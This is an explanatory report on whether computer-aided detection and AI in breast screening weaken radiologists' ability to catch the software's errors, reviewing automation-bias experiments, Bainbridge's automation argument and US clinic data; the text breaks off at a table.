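# Does AI assistance erode the expertise humans need to oversee it? Evidence from breast screening and beyond

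## How mammograms are read and what overseeing an AI asks of the reader

Human oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means that a person checks its output and can correct or overrule it. Many plans for using AI safely rely on that person being skilled enough to catch the system's errors. Researchers don't yet know whether working with AI weakens this skill, but breast screening offers an unusually long record for studying the question. The people who read mammograms, the X-ray images used in screening, have worked with computer prompts since 1998. Many of the cancers they miss are found within a few years, so researchers can count the readers' errors as well as their successes.

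### The reader's task

Screening programmes offer mammograms at regular intervals to women without symptoms. In England the National Health Service (NHS) invites women every three years from the age of 50 until they turn 71. A reader examines each woman's images and decides whether to recall her for further tests or send her a normal result. Under the NHS's *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice*, readers may be radiologists, breast clinicians or radiographers with extra training. Many also work in the clinics that carry out the further tests, where they learn the results for the women they recalled.

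Cancer is rare among the women screened. According to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026), screening found 19,291 cancers among 2.15 million women in 2024/25, or 9.0 per 1,000. At that rate, a reader who examines 5,000 mammograms a year will encounter about 45 such cancers, fewer than one a week. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest that each reader examine between 3,500 and 11,000 mammograms a year, though the guideline panel rated the evidence for that range as very uncertain.

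Sensitivity is the share of cancers that readers recall. Specificity is the share of cancer-free cases that they do not recall. A reader who recalls women on weaker suspicion will usually catch more cancers but also recall more healthy women, so neither figure means much without the other. In a cohort of 22,673 women described in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, readers recalled 3.1 per cent, about 700, and further tests found cancer in 115. Roughly five recalls in six were false alarms, yet specificity was about 97 per cent because nearly all the women screened were healthy.

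Sensitivity is harder to measure because nobody knows at the time which of the women sent home have cancer. Programmes estimate it from interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one is due. The official English guidance *Breast screening* gives a rate of about 3 interval cancers for every 1,000 women screened, compared with about 9 cancers found at screening. The programme as a whole therefore finds roughly three quarters of the cancers diagnosed within a screening cycle.

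Readers could have prevented few of the remainder. When reviewers re-examine the earlier mammogram, they see no cancer in about 80 per cent of cases, and in 13 per cent the changes are too subtle for most readers to detect. Most readers would have detected the other 7 per cent, which amount to about one cancer for every 5,000 women screened. Interval cancer rates are therefore an insensitive measure of readers' skill. If readers missed twice as many of these detectable cancers, the English rate would rise only from 3.0 to about 3.2 per 1,000.

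### One reader or two

European programmes commonly guard against missed cancers by double reading, in which two readers judge each mammogram and a rule settles their disagreements. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) described two British centres with different rules. One recalled every woman whom either reader had marked for recall. At the other, readers scored each case from one to five. A score of three or more from either reader meant recall, a one from both meant no recall, and a two led to a discussion.

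According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service*, double reading without such discussion finds about 10 per cent more cancers but also increases recalls. Arbitration, in which a further reader or a meeting decides the disputed cases, brings recalls back down. The NHS's *Arbitration guidance* points out that arbitration cannot raise sensitivity, because a cancer that both readers passed never reaches the arbitrator. In the cohort of 22,673 women, 6.3 per cent of mammograms went to a consensus meeting, and the readers recalled about half that number.

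In the United States, one reader usually decides alone. Solveig Hofvind, who heads Norway's screening programme, and the American radiologist Christoph Lee called this a "single-reader paradigm" in an editorial letter covered in AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography make sense?*. American readers recall about 10 to 12 per cent of women per round, while European programmes generally aim for 3 to 7 per cent, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

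Screening depends less on any one reader's alertness when two people read each mammogram. If a single reader overlooks a cancer that the software also missed, the woman is not recalled for further tests. With double reading, a colleague may still catch the cancer, but this is less likely if both readers see the same computer output and are reassured because the software left the area unmarked.

### What the software shows

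Computer-aided detection (CAD), the older kind of software, scans a digital copy of the mammogram and places prompts on areas with suspicious features. In the typical procedure, as Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues describe it in *Computer Aided Detection*, the reader first interprets the mammogram as usual, then switches on the prompts, checks whether any point to something overlooked, and revises the decision if necessary. CAD does not recommend for or against recall, and the absence of a prompt is not meant as reassurance. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, note that readers received emphatic instructions not to skip unmarked areas.

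Most of what CAD marks is harmless, so readers who use it routinely dismiss false prompts. Gilbert and colleagues used a version that put an asterisk on possible masses and a triangle on possible calcifications (tiny calcium deposits). At their settings, the software averaged about 1.5 false mass prompts and 1.0 false calcification prompts per woman. About 64 per cent of the cancer-free cases had at least one prompt, and readers recalled only 7 per cent of those.

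Readers seldom see cancers that the software has missed. These misses include both unmarked cancers, on images with no prompts, and incorrectly marked cancers, on images with prompts only in the wrong place. If the software marks nine cancers in ten, a reader whose 5,000 mammograms a year include 45 cancers will come across four or five that it missed, and may learn of some only when they surface as interval cancers. Strigini and colleagues thought readers might see too few misses to notice even a change in how often they happen.

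Later systems use deep learning to derive their criteria from large collections of past images. They typically score each suspicious region and the case as a whole, so the reader sees a degree of suspicion as well as a location. The version of CAD that Gilbert and colleagues used already showed degrees of suspicion, with a larger prompt meaning a higher estimated likelihood of cancer. A case score goes further, because a low one amounts to an opinion that nothing on the images needs attention. To catch a cancer the system has missed, the reader then has to disagree with that opinion, whereas with CAD the reader had to keep looking beyond the prompts.

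Case scores also allow triage, in which the score determines how much human attention a mammogram gets. Ten Italian scientific societies recommend using AI to sort mammograms into those for one reader and those for two, in guidelines covered by AuntMinnieEurope's *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI*. The European Commission's panel has been more cautious. It suggests using AI to support double reading but advises against replacing the second reader with AI, both on very low-certainty evidence.

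### Bainbridge's argument

The worry is that AI assistance weakens the oversight that is supposed to make it safe. Overseeing an AI requires noticing its errors, which takes skill and attention. People keep a skill by practising it, and on this argument AI assistance reduces both the practice and the attention.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing about chemical plants, power stations and aircraft. She observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Automation itself makes both jobs harder. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, whereas an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it swing around the target. After a long period of monitoring, a once experienced operator may control the process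 like an inexperienced one. The operator also has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

Bainbridge argued that knowledge fades too. People best retrieve what they use often, and they come to understand a process only by acting on it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge also cited the psychologist Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments as showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. It is also difficult for a person to check a machine that the owners installed because it does the job better than the person.

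Bainbridge also observed that the supervisors of the early 1980s relied on experience from when they had run their plants by hand, which their successors would lack. The paper's "final irony" is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs manual intervention, may require the most spending on training.

This argument may apply less to screening with CAD, because the reader still examines every mammogram, unlike an operator monitoring a quiet control panel, and frequent false prompts keep the reader's judgement in use. A prompt on a cancer the reader had overlooked may also teach the reader something. Loss of practice seems more plausible where AI takes cases away from readers altogether. *Ontological deskilling* describes the medical concern in this way, arguing that clinicians who delegate a task lose chances for repetition, correction and consolidation. Attention is more vulnerable,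 since a reader can start searching less carefully on the first day with the software. But readers already spent long sessions looking for rare cancers before computers were introduced, so readers using AI should be compared with unaided readers who also get tired and distracted. The argument's last premise, that AI reduces practice and attention enough to matter, needs to be tested by measurement.

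### Automation bias, deskilling and never-skilling

Two probabilities help distinguish two things that could go wrong. Let *u* be the chance that a particular reader recalls a particular cancer unaided by any computer output. Let *h*₀ be the chance that the same reader recalls the same cancer when the software is on and has missed it.

- **Automation bias** is *h*₀ below *u* at one time. The reader does worse on the case because of the machine's output than the same reader would have done without it.
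- **Deskilling** is a fall in *u* over time that using the machine has caused.

Alberdi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias errors. In errors of omission, the reader fails to recall a cancer because the software did not highlight it. In errors of commission, the reader recalls a healthy woman because of a false prompt. The inequality above covers errors of omission, while errors of commission lower specificity.

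Automation bias should disappear when the software is off, but deskilling would remain. Deskilling can also hide automation bias. Suppose a reader starts with *u* at 0.80 and *h*₀ at 0.60, and over some years *u* drops to 0.60 while *h*₀ stays the same. A test at that point would find no automation bias, because the reader now does equally badly with and without the software.

Trainees face a separate risk, never-skilling, which means failing to acquire a skill because the machine was there during training, so that *u* never reaches the level it otherwise would have. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* attributes this to AI displacing the mental work that would have built the skill. Natali (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, calls much the same thing "upskilling inhibition". Bainbridge raised the same problem about later generations of control-room operators.

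### What the reader and the machine find together

Two more quantities give the overall result. Let *m* be the share of cancers that the machine marks, and *h*₁ the reader's chance of recalling a cancer when it does. Then

P(found) = *m*·*h*₁ + (1 − *m*)·*h*₀

The first product covers the cancers that the software marked and the reader recalled. The second covers those that the software missed but the reader recalled, which is the part that depends on oversight. Strigini and colleagues wrote the same identity in terms of misses. The identity is true by definition and requires no assumptions about how readers behave.

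In an invented example, a reader has *u* = 0.80 for every cancer and uses software that marks 90 per cent of them. With the software on, the reader recalls 85 per cent of the marked cancers and 60 per cent of the unmarked ones (*h*₀ = 0.60). Together they find 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.825 of all cancers, more than the reader found alone, despite a clear automation bias. If *h*₀ then halves to 0.30, the reader catches only half as many of the cancers the software misses, but the total falls by just three percentage points, to 0.795. A programme that monitors only the total could easily overlook the change.

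Better software does not remove the dependence on the reader either. As *m* approaches 1, the total approaches *h*₁, and Strigini and colleagues concluded that improving the software cannot reduce misses below the rate at which readers dismiss correctly marked cancers. They also showed that averages mislead when cases differ in difficulty. In their numerical example, nine cancers in ten are easy, and readers recall 86 per cent of these when marked and 82 per cent when not. For the difficult tenth, the figures are 60 and 10 per cent. Cutting the software's misses tenfold among the easy cancers raises the overall share found from 81.1 to 81.3 per cent. The same improvement among the difficult ones raises it to 82.9 per cent, because readers rely more on the prompt for those cancers.

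### Which studies can show which effect

Comparing the cancers that the software marked with those it did not cannot establish automation bias, because the two groups contain different cancers. In Gilbert and colleagues' data, readers recalled 97 of 119 cancers with a prompt in the right place (82 per cent) and 29 of 193 without one (15 per cent). The gap between *h*₁ and *h*₀ is large, but many of these cancers came to light only years after the mammogram in question, and some may have left little on it for anyone to see. The software correctly marked 94 per cent of the cancers that the original screen had found and 17 per cent of the later ones. If the same cancers are hard for both readers and software, a gap will appear even when readers ignore the prompts completely. The comparison also does not measure *u*, and Strigini and colleagues warned against assuming that a reader whom the tool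 has misled performs like a reader with no tool.

A study of automation bias therefore needs to show the same cancers with and without the software, preferably to the same readers. *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) used such data from a British experiment by Paul Taylor's team. Each of 50 readers judged the same 180 mammograms once with CAD and once without, in an order randomised separately for each reader. Sixty of the cases were cancers, and the software had failed to mark 15 of them correctly. For those 15, the difference between the two readings estimates *h*₀ − *u* directly.

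Even with this design, averages need careful interpretation. Povyakalo and colleagues point out that the change in sensitivity equals the share of decisions the software corrected minus the share it made wrong, so zero may mean either that the software had no influence or that its help and harm cancelled out. Cancers also made up a third of the cases in the experiment, compared with about one in a hundred in real screening, and readers who expect to find cancer may search differently.

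Such an experiment tests people at only one moment, so it cannot detect deskilling. To do that, researchers have to test people without the software before and after a period of using it. They also need a comparison group who went without it over the same period, because unaided performance can change for other reasons, such as a heavier workload or a different mix of patients. Routine records are little help once the software is always on, because they reflect the combined performance of the reader and the AI. This includes the personal recall and cancer detection rates that NHS readers review at an annual appraisal.

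Trials that randomly assign women to AI-supported or ordinary reading have a similar limitation. They can show whether readers with AI find more cancers, the most important question for a screening programme, but they do not isolate *h*₀. If the same readers serve both groups and using the AI erodes their unaided skill, the ordinary group's results will also get worse, making the AI look better than it should. Testing for never-skilling requires comparing trainees who learned with AI to similar trainees who learned without it, with both groups reading unaided in the final test.

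## British experiments on cancers the computer did not mark

Paul Taylor's team at University College London wanted to know whether a less qualified reader with CAD could replace a radiologist as the second reader. Between January 2001 and July 2002, 50 readers (30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians) at five English screening centres judged the team's 180 cases with and without CAD. The cases included 60 cancers, 40 of which screening had found. The other 20 were interval cancers that the original readers had missed but a panel could see on the mammograms in hindsight. Readers saw the CAD prompts on a printout and waited at least a week between their two readings of a set.

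Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005) reported in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity* that the prompts made no significant difference to either measure. Their second experiment favoured the software because it used 44 cancers that a reader had previously missed, with preference given to ones that CAD had marked. Sensitivity among the 35 readers rose from 78 to 81 per cent with CAD, just short of statistical significance.

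A group at City University in London that studied the reliability of computer systems obtained the data and found signs that readers had not ignored the prompts, which had been one possible explanation. In *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) separated the cancers that CAD had marked correctly from those it had missed. With CAD, readers missed fewer of the cancers it had marked correctly (12.4 per cent, compared with 14.0 per cent without it) but more of those it had missed (59.4 per cent, compared with 57.1 per cent).

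Neither change is significant by itself, but the two differ in direction. When CAD had marked a cancer correctly, readers recalled it only in the reading with CAD 147 times and only in the reading without CAD 113 times. When CAD had missed the cancer, the counts were 73 and 89. A contrast that large would arise by chance about three times in a hundred. That calculation treats all 422 changes of mind as independent, but they come from only 50 readers and 60 cancers, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks.

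CAD had its clearest effect on healthy women. When a cancer-free case carried no prompts, readers wrongly recalled the woman 9.7 per cent of the time with CAD and 15.5 per cent without. Readers seemed to treat the absence of prompts as evidence that nothing was wrong. This spared some healthy women a recall, but it could also lead readers to miss a cancer that the software had not marked. Taylor's sets of 60 cases contained only one or two unmarked cancers each, too few to tell whether this happened.

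### Twenty cancers that CAD missed

For *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases from the software manufacturer's archive. Of the 30 cancers in the set, CAD had marked 10 correctly, placed prompts only in the wrong areas on 11, and left 9 unmarked. The researchers kept the size of the set and the number of correctly marked cancers close to those in the trial so that readers would assume the two sets were similar and not notice that CAD now missed two cancers in three.

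Twenty readers from Taylor's trial judged the set with CAD and recalled 52 per cent of the cancers. In the trial, readers with CAD had recalled about 76 per cent. The researchers could not tell whether the software had misled the readers or the cancers were just very hard to see, so they added an unplanned comparison group of 19 other readers, who judged the same cases without CAD.

| Cancers | Recalled with CAD (20 readers) | Recalled without CAD (19 other readers) |
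|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 52% | 68% |
| 10 correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| 11 incorrectly marked | 53% | 66% |
| 9 unmarked | 21% | 46% |

The cancers were hard to detect, since even readers without CAD missed about a third of them. But readers with CAD missed many more, and the gap was widest for unmarked cancers. The difference was statistically significant for unmarked and incorrectly marked cancers, but not for correctly marked ones.

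Six senior readers from the group without CAD then re-examined the cancers, knowing where each one was. The researchers concluded from their comments that six cancers were probably invisible on the mammogram. The researchers excluded these six, because no reader could be blamed for missing them, and recalculated. Sensitivity was then 61 per cent with CAD and 73 per cent without. For unmarked cancers it was 33 per cent with CAD and 54 per cent without, and for incorrectly marked ones 55 and 67 per cent. All three differences remained significant. But four of the six excluded cancers were unmarked, so the recalculated comparison for unmarked cancers used only five women's mammograms.

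### How a missing prompt could mislead a reader

Alberdi and colleagues proposed two mechanisms. A reader who sees no prompts might stop searching early and never notice the cancer. Or the reader might notice an ambiguous feature but take the missing prompt as a sign that it is harmless. That would be using CAD to help interpret a feature, although the manufacturer designed it only to help find one.

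The City group had better evidence for reassurance than for early stopping. Its collaborators spent about a month watching readers in trial sessions and everyday practice, and asked them to think aloud. Some readers treated a missing prompt as a reason not to recall. One relied on a prompt in a doubtful case, saying "without the prompt I'd probably let it go". Readers also formed expectations about which features the software would mark. Alberdi and colleagues reported in 2005 that they had found no evidence of reduced attention in either the trial or the follow-up. But readers who think aloud can describe only what they have noticed, so this method is much better at revealing reassurance than at revealing a search that ended too soon.

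Taylor's readers had also marked each suspicious spot on a paper form. *CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008) used these forms to study 45 cancers that at least one reader had failed to recall. An expert had identified 82 separate cancerous features in these cancers. With CAD on, readers marked the correctly prompted features 1.6 percentage points more often than without it, and the remaining features 4.7 points less often. Both changes were significant, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that readers ignored the software. The forms do not show which of the two mechanisms was responsible, because a reader who noticed a feature and dismissed it may not have marked it.

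The same forms showed that some recalls were correct by luck. In about 13.5 per cent of the recalls of these 45 cancers, the reader had pointed to something other than the cancer. Such a recall might not lead to a diagnosis. There were 196 such recalls with CAD and 196 without, so they did not bias the overall comparison.

A reader may have good reason to find a missing prompt reassuring. Most mammograms carry prompts, as Alberdi and colleagues pointed out, so their absence can be more informative than their presence. Suppose that nine women in 1,000 have cancer, and that CAD leaves one of the nine cancers and 36 per cent of the cancer-free cases unmarked. The second figure comes from the sample that Gilbert and colleagues examined. About 358 women then have mammograms without prompts, and one of them has cancer, compared with about one in 111 among all 1,000 women. The odds of cancer among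 women without prompts are therefore roughly a third of the odds for the whole group.

That calculation, however, applies to an average woman, not to one whose mammogram the reader already finds ambiguous. CAD tended to miss the cancers that readers also found difficult. In Taylor's trial, unaided readers missed 57 per cent of the cancers that CAD had missed and only 14 per cent of the others. When a possible cancer is subtle, the absence of a prompt is therefore much weaker evidence of health than the overall figures imply, and a reader who gives it the usual weight will be wrongly reassured.

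Readers may not notice this happening. Ten of the 20 who had used CAD in the follow-up returned a questionnaire. Four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the trial, but the proportion had roughly doubled. Eight thought the cases were as easy as before or easier. Five found the prompts more useful than in the trial because fewer were distracting. Ten replies are too few to show how common such misjudgements were. They can arise because a reader who misses an unmarked cancer believes the woman is healthy, and so thinks the software was right not to mark anything.

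### Weaknesses of the comparison

The 2004 comparison did not randomly assign readers to work with or without CAD, which is a serious weakness. The researchers recruited the second group only after seeing the first group's results. They describe the groups as equivalent in experience and qualifications, but 12 of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without. The readers without CAD may also have been generally more willing to recall women. They recalled 14 per cent of the healthy women, compared with 10 per cent in the other group, although this difference was not significant. Four of the readers without CAD recalled one of the probably invisible cancers and six recalled another, while nobody with CAD recalled either.

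Readers with CAD also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers, by nine points. Missing prompts cannot explain this gap, since the prompts were there. If it reflects a general difference between the groups, it should be subtracted from the other gaps too. After the six invisible cancers are removed, this rough correction leaves a gap of about 12 points for unmarked cancers and only three for incorrectly marked ones. The nine-point gap could be chance, in which case the correction is too severe. Still, the evidence that readers lose sensitivity when there are no prompts is stronger than the evidence that they do so when prompts are in the wrong place.

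Half the cases were cancers, an even less realistic share than in Taylor's trial. Both groups read the same cases, so the high share alone is unlikely to have caused the difference between them, but it may have affected the size of that difference. The readers also did not have earlier mammograms, medical records or a colleague's opinion, any of which might have corrected false reassurance from the computer.

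Finally, the readers with CAD had learned to trust a better tool in Taylor's trial. In each of that trial's sets, six to 11 cancer-free cases and one or two cancers had no prompts. In the new set, 18 cancer-free cases and nine cancers had none, so one unprompted case in three was a cancer. The researchers deliberately did not warn the readers, who might otherwise have given less weight to missing prompts. The experiment therefore measured how people respond when software gets worse without their knowledge, and the loss would probably be smaller with a tool whose failures they knew well. Software can also change unnoticed outside the laboratory. Paola Clauser raised this risk in connection with software updates in an editorial on a study of modern AI, covered by Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

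### Which readers CAD helped and which it hindered

Taylor's original data avoid the problem of unmatched groups, because every reader judged every case both ways. Povyakalo and colleagues used them to ask whether the effect of CAD depended on the reader and the cancer. They measured a cancer's difficulty, *d*, as the share of readers who missed it without CAD. For each reader they calculated discriminating ability, *s*, from the readings without CAD:

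*s* = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A reader who recalls women at random scores 0, and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers ranged from 0.37 to 0.76.

The researchers then fitted two logistic regressions, one to the readings with CAD and one to those without, to estimate the probability of a recall from *d* and *s*. A stepwise procedure tested powers and products of *d* and *s*, and kept a term only if it improved the fit enough to justify the added complexity. Subtracting the estimate without CAD from the estimate with it gives the software's apparent effect on the probability of a recall for any pairing of reader and cancer.

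These effects, plotted as a map, were positive in some regions and negative in others. Povyakalo and colleagues drew dividing lines where the pattern seemed to change, at *s* = 0.65 and *d* = 0.5, then went back to the readers' actual decisions. The 44 readers below the line for ability recalled slightly more of the 45 easier cancers with CAD, a gain in sensitivity of 0.016 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.003 to 0.028). The six most discriminating readers recalled fewer of the 15 difficult cancers with CAD, a loss in sensitivity of 0.145 (0.034 to 0.257).

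If the loss is real, it occurs where oversight matters most. CAD had correctly marked only about a quarter of the difficult cancers, so readers had to find the rest themselves. Without CAD, the six best readers recalled 40 per cent of the difficult cancers and the other 44 recalled 29 per cent. A loss of 14.5 points would take the best readers down to about 26 per cent, slightly below what the others achieved without CAD.

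But six readers judging 15 cancers made only 90 decisions, and the loss amounts to about 13 of them. The researchers also chose the dividing lines after seeing where the effects lay. A confidence interval calculated afterwards does not account for the many other lines they could have drawn, so it tends to make the contrast look more certain than it is. They called their analysis exploratory for this reason.

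Another problem is that the six readers were selected for their good results without CAD. Some of them had probably been partly lucky, so their results with CAD would be expected to be somewhat worse even if the software had no effect. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this had little influence, because discriminating ability was not significantly correlated with sensitivity in the readings without CAD. But the p-value was 0.08, so the lack of significance is weak evidence that selection didn't matter.

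In their 2008 study of the paper forms, Alberdi and colleagues dealt with the problem better by rating each reader on all the readings, with and without CAD. The top 10 to 20 per cent of readers still seemed to do worse with CAD on features of moderate difficulty. This result came from the same trial, so it is not a replication. It also concerned features that CAD had correctly prompted, which suggests that good readers may find prompts distracting or have learned to distrust them. In the 2013 analysis, the best readers showed no significant loss on either the cancers CAD had marked or those it had missed when the two groups were analysed separately. Whether CAD hinders the best readers is worth testing with new readers, but these data do not establish that it does or that missing prompts would be the cause.

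### An American experiment and the break-even point

In a similar experiment published in 2006, a team led by Stephen Taplin in Seattle again had the same readers work both with and without CAD. Patient Care's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer* gives the main results. Nineteen radiologists read 341 mammograms twice, six months apart. A third of the women had developed cancer within a year of the mammogram, a third in the following year, and a third had remained free of cancer.

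For cancers diagnosed within a year, overall sensitivity hardly changed, at 63.2 per cent without CAD and 62 per cent with it. Sensitivity went from 82.7 to 83.1 per cent for lesions that CAD marked, but fell from 37.4 to 30.1 per cent for visible lesions that it did not mark. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant, and cancers diagnosed later showed a similar pattern. Taplin thought that the radiologists "may have been deferring to computer-assisted detection" over their own interpretation. Because the study compared each radiologist's readings with and without CAD, it is firmer evidence of automation bias than the British follow-up, and its smaller loss of about seven points is probably a better guide to the size of the bias.

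Whether such a loss outweighs the gain depends on how often each occurs. Let *u*₁ be the reader's unaided chance of recalling a cancer that the software marks and *u*₀ the chance for one that it misses. With *m*, *h*₁ and *h*₀ as before, switching CAD on changes overall sensitivity by

*m*·(*h*₁ − *u*₁) − (1 − *m*)·(*u*₀ − *h*₀)

The two terms cancel out when

*m* = (*u*₀ − *h*₀) / [(*u*₀ − *h*₀) + (*h*₁ − *u*₁)]

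In Taplin's experiment, readers with CAD lost 7.3 points of sensitivity on unmarked lesions and gained 0.4 points on marked ones. The software would therefore have to mark about 95 per cent of such lesions (7.3 / 7.7) before readers with CAD found as many as readers without it. If it marked 90 per cent, which is an impressive detection rate, the readers' overall sensitivity would still fall slightly, by about 0.4 points.

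The 95 per cent figure is fragile because it depends heavily on the tiny gain. If the true gain were two points and the loss were the same, the break-even point would drop to 78 per cent. In Taylor's trial, readers gained about 1.6 points on correctly marked cancers and lost about 2.3 on the rest, which puts the break-even point lower still, at about 60 per cent. CAD had correctly marked 75 per cent of the trial's cancers, so overall sensitivity rose, but only by about half a point, far too little to detect.

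The calculation also assumes that the gain and the loss stay the same as the software improves, but they may change because a better tool leaves different cancers unmarked and people may trust it more. The value of *m* also depends on which cancers are counted. An earlier evaluation estimated that the software in Taylor's trial detected about 90 per cent of cancers. In Gilbert and colleagues' data, the detection rate drops from 94 to 38 per cent when later cancers are included. CAD may have been well below the break-even point for the later cancers that were already visible.

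### Correct prompts that readers ignored

*Clinically missed cancer* (Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2012) found that radiologists did not simply defer to the software, which would have meant recalling nearly every cancer it marked. Eight American radiologists read 300 cases, including 66 in which the original reader had missed a cancer. They first gave an opinion unaided, then looked at the prompts and could revise it, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologists prove hasty in dismissing breast CAD*, a report on an earlier stage of the study. With the prompts, sensitivity rose from 58 to 64 per cent and recalls rose by a similar proportion, but the radiologists ignored 71 per cent of the correct prompts. This figure must refer to cancers they had not already decided to recall, since they recalled nearly two thirds of the cancers overall.

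In a later trial by Fiona Gilbert's team, readers using CAD ignored correct marks on 16 of the 201 cancers, according to AuntMinnie's *Why are correct CAD marks ignored*. These British readers were not necessarily far more receptive to prompts than Nishikawa's radiologists, because the 201 include many cancers they would have recalled without any prompt. A prompt can help only when the reader would otherwise have passed the case, and Nishikawa's radiologists dismissed most prompts of that kind.

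Their scepticism is understandable, because prompts rarely help. Nishikawa explained to Yeager (2012), in *In CAD We Trust*, that about four in 1,000 women screened have a cancer, and a radiologist may miss one of the four. CAD puts about two false marks on each woman's images, so the radiologist has to look at some 2,000 false marks for each one that reveals an overlooked cancer. The radiologists in the experiment were also twice as likely to reject a correct prompt when CAD had marked the cancer on only one of the two views in which it was visible. These cancers tended to be subtle.

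Readers who ignore prompts can still be misled by their absence. Prompts are so common that one more barely changes the odds of cancer, while their absence is rarer and does lower the odds. A reader can therefore dismiss a correct prompt too quickly on one mammogram and be too easily reassured by a missing prompt on the next. Both errors reduce sensitivity and are compatible with the small average effects in these experiments.

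Gilbert and colleagues drew a more favourable conclusion from their 2008 data. They said the 29 recalls of cancers without a correct prompt showed that missing prompts had not misled their readers. Those recalls show only that readers did not always defer to the software. Nobody knows how many of the other unprompted cancers the same readers would have recalled with the software off.

Nishikawa's experiment cannot fill that gap, because it was designed to measure what prompts add to an opinion the radiologist has already formed. The radiologists knew the prompts were coming when they formed that opinion. If this made them search less thoroughly, their unaided sensitivity would have been higher than 58 per cent in a session without CAD, and part of the six-point gain would only have made up for the lost effort.

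## Computer-aided detection in ordinary clinics after 1998

The readers in the British and American experiments used CAD for only a few sessions. In ordinary American clinics, radiologists worked with it daily for years, long enough for any loss of skill to develop. Registries linked the mammograms from these clinics to later cancer diagnoses, so researchers could compare hundreds of thousands of examinations read with and without the software.

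### How CAD spread

The Food and Drug Administration approved CAD for mammography in 1998, but clinics were slow to adopt it. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reported that less than 5 per cent of American screening mammograms used CAD in 2001. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, began to pay more for CAD, and use rose quickly. *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010) found in Medicare's billing records that CAD's share of screening mammograms rose from 39 per cent in 2004 to 74 per cent in 2008. In 2008 the share was 81 per cent in private offices and 70 per cent in hospitals.

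Clinics had reasons to use CAD that did not depend on evidence of benefit. *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* (Yee, 2011) quotes several from an editorial by Donald Berry of the MD Anderson Cancer Center. Digital mammography machines came with the software built in, Medicare paid $16.50 per examination for it in 2008, and radiologists found its marks comforting. Berry also thought that pointing to CAD might help a radiologist defend against a malpractice suit. By 2015 Medicare had cut its payment to about $7, but many private insurers paid over $20, and Lehman and colleagues estimated that CAD cost more than $400 million a year in total.

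### Clinics before and after installation

In 2007 Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues published a comparison of 43 clinics in three states, seven of which installed CAD between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2 to 87.2 per cent and the biopsy rate rose by nearly 20 per cent. Sensitivity rose from 80.4 to 84.0 per cent, but after installation the clinics screened only 156 women with cancer, too few to rule out chance. Yee (2008), in *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, reports the objections that followed. Radiologists had used CAD for only 7 per cent of the mammograms, and those who used it were fairly new to it, averaging 821 examinations.

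In 2011, Fenton's team published a larger study, *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice*. It covered more than 1.6 million film mammograms at 90 clinics from 1998 to 2006. Twenty-five of the clinics adopted CAD and used it for an average of 27.5 months. The team reported odds ratios, which divide the odds of a result with CAD by the odds without it, so 1 means no difference. The odds ratio for specificity was 0.87 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.85 to 0.89), a small but clear increase in false alarms. The odds ratio was 1.06 (0.84 to 1.33) for sensitivity and 0.96 (0.75 to 1.24) for sensitivity to invasive cancers alone. Both intervals are consistent with either a modest gain or a modest loss.

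Clinics that installed CAD found 3.6 cancers per 1,000 mammograms beforehand and 3.2 afterwards, Yee reports. After the researchers adjusted for the period of the examination and the women's characteristics, including their use of hormone therapy, the odds ratio for finding a cancer was 1.01, or almost no difference, according to MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* (2011). The raw drop therefore probably reflected changes in who came for screening, and when, more than changes in how well radiologists read mammograms. Anyone looking for deskilling in a clinic's records from before and after installation could easily mistake such a drop for lost skill.

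*Short-Term Outcomes of Screening Mammography Using Computer-Aided Detection*, also by Fenton's team, covers 163,099 Medicare enrollees aged 67 to 89 who were screened between 2001 and 2006. According to NEJM Journal Watch, women screened with CAD were diagnosed more often with ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and, in some women, never would. *Is CAD Enhanced Mammography Effective?* reports that among women without cancer, extra imaging rose by 19 per cent with CAD and biopsies by 10 per cent.

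The extra false alarms look like errors of commission. The sensitivity results are harder to interpret, because a clinic's sensitivity would stay level if CAD had no effect or if it made up for skill the radiologists had lost.

### 625,625 digital mammograms

Lehman and colleagues studied digital mammograms, which Fenton's 2011 study had left out. They analysed 625,625 examinations of 323,973 women, read by 271 radiologists at 66 clinics between 2003 and 2009. Doctors diagnosed cancer in 3,159 of the women within a year of a screening examination and before the next one. Eighty-two of the radiologists always used CAD, 82 never did, and 107 used it for some mammograms but not others.

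| | With CAD | Without CAD |
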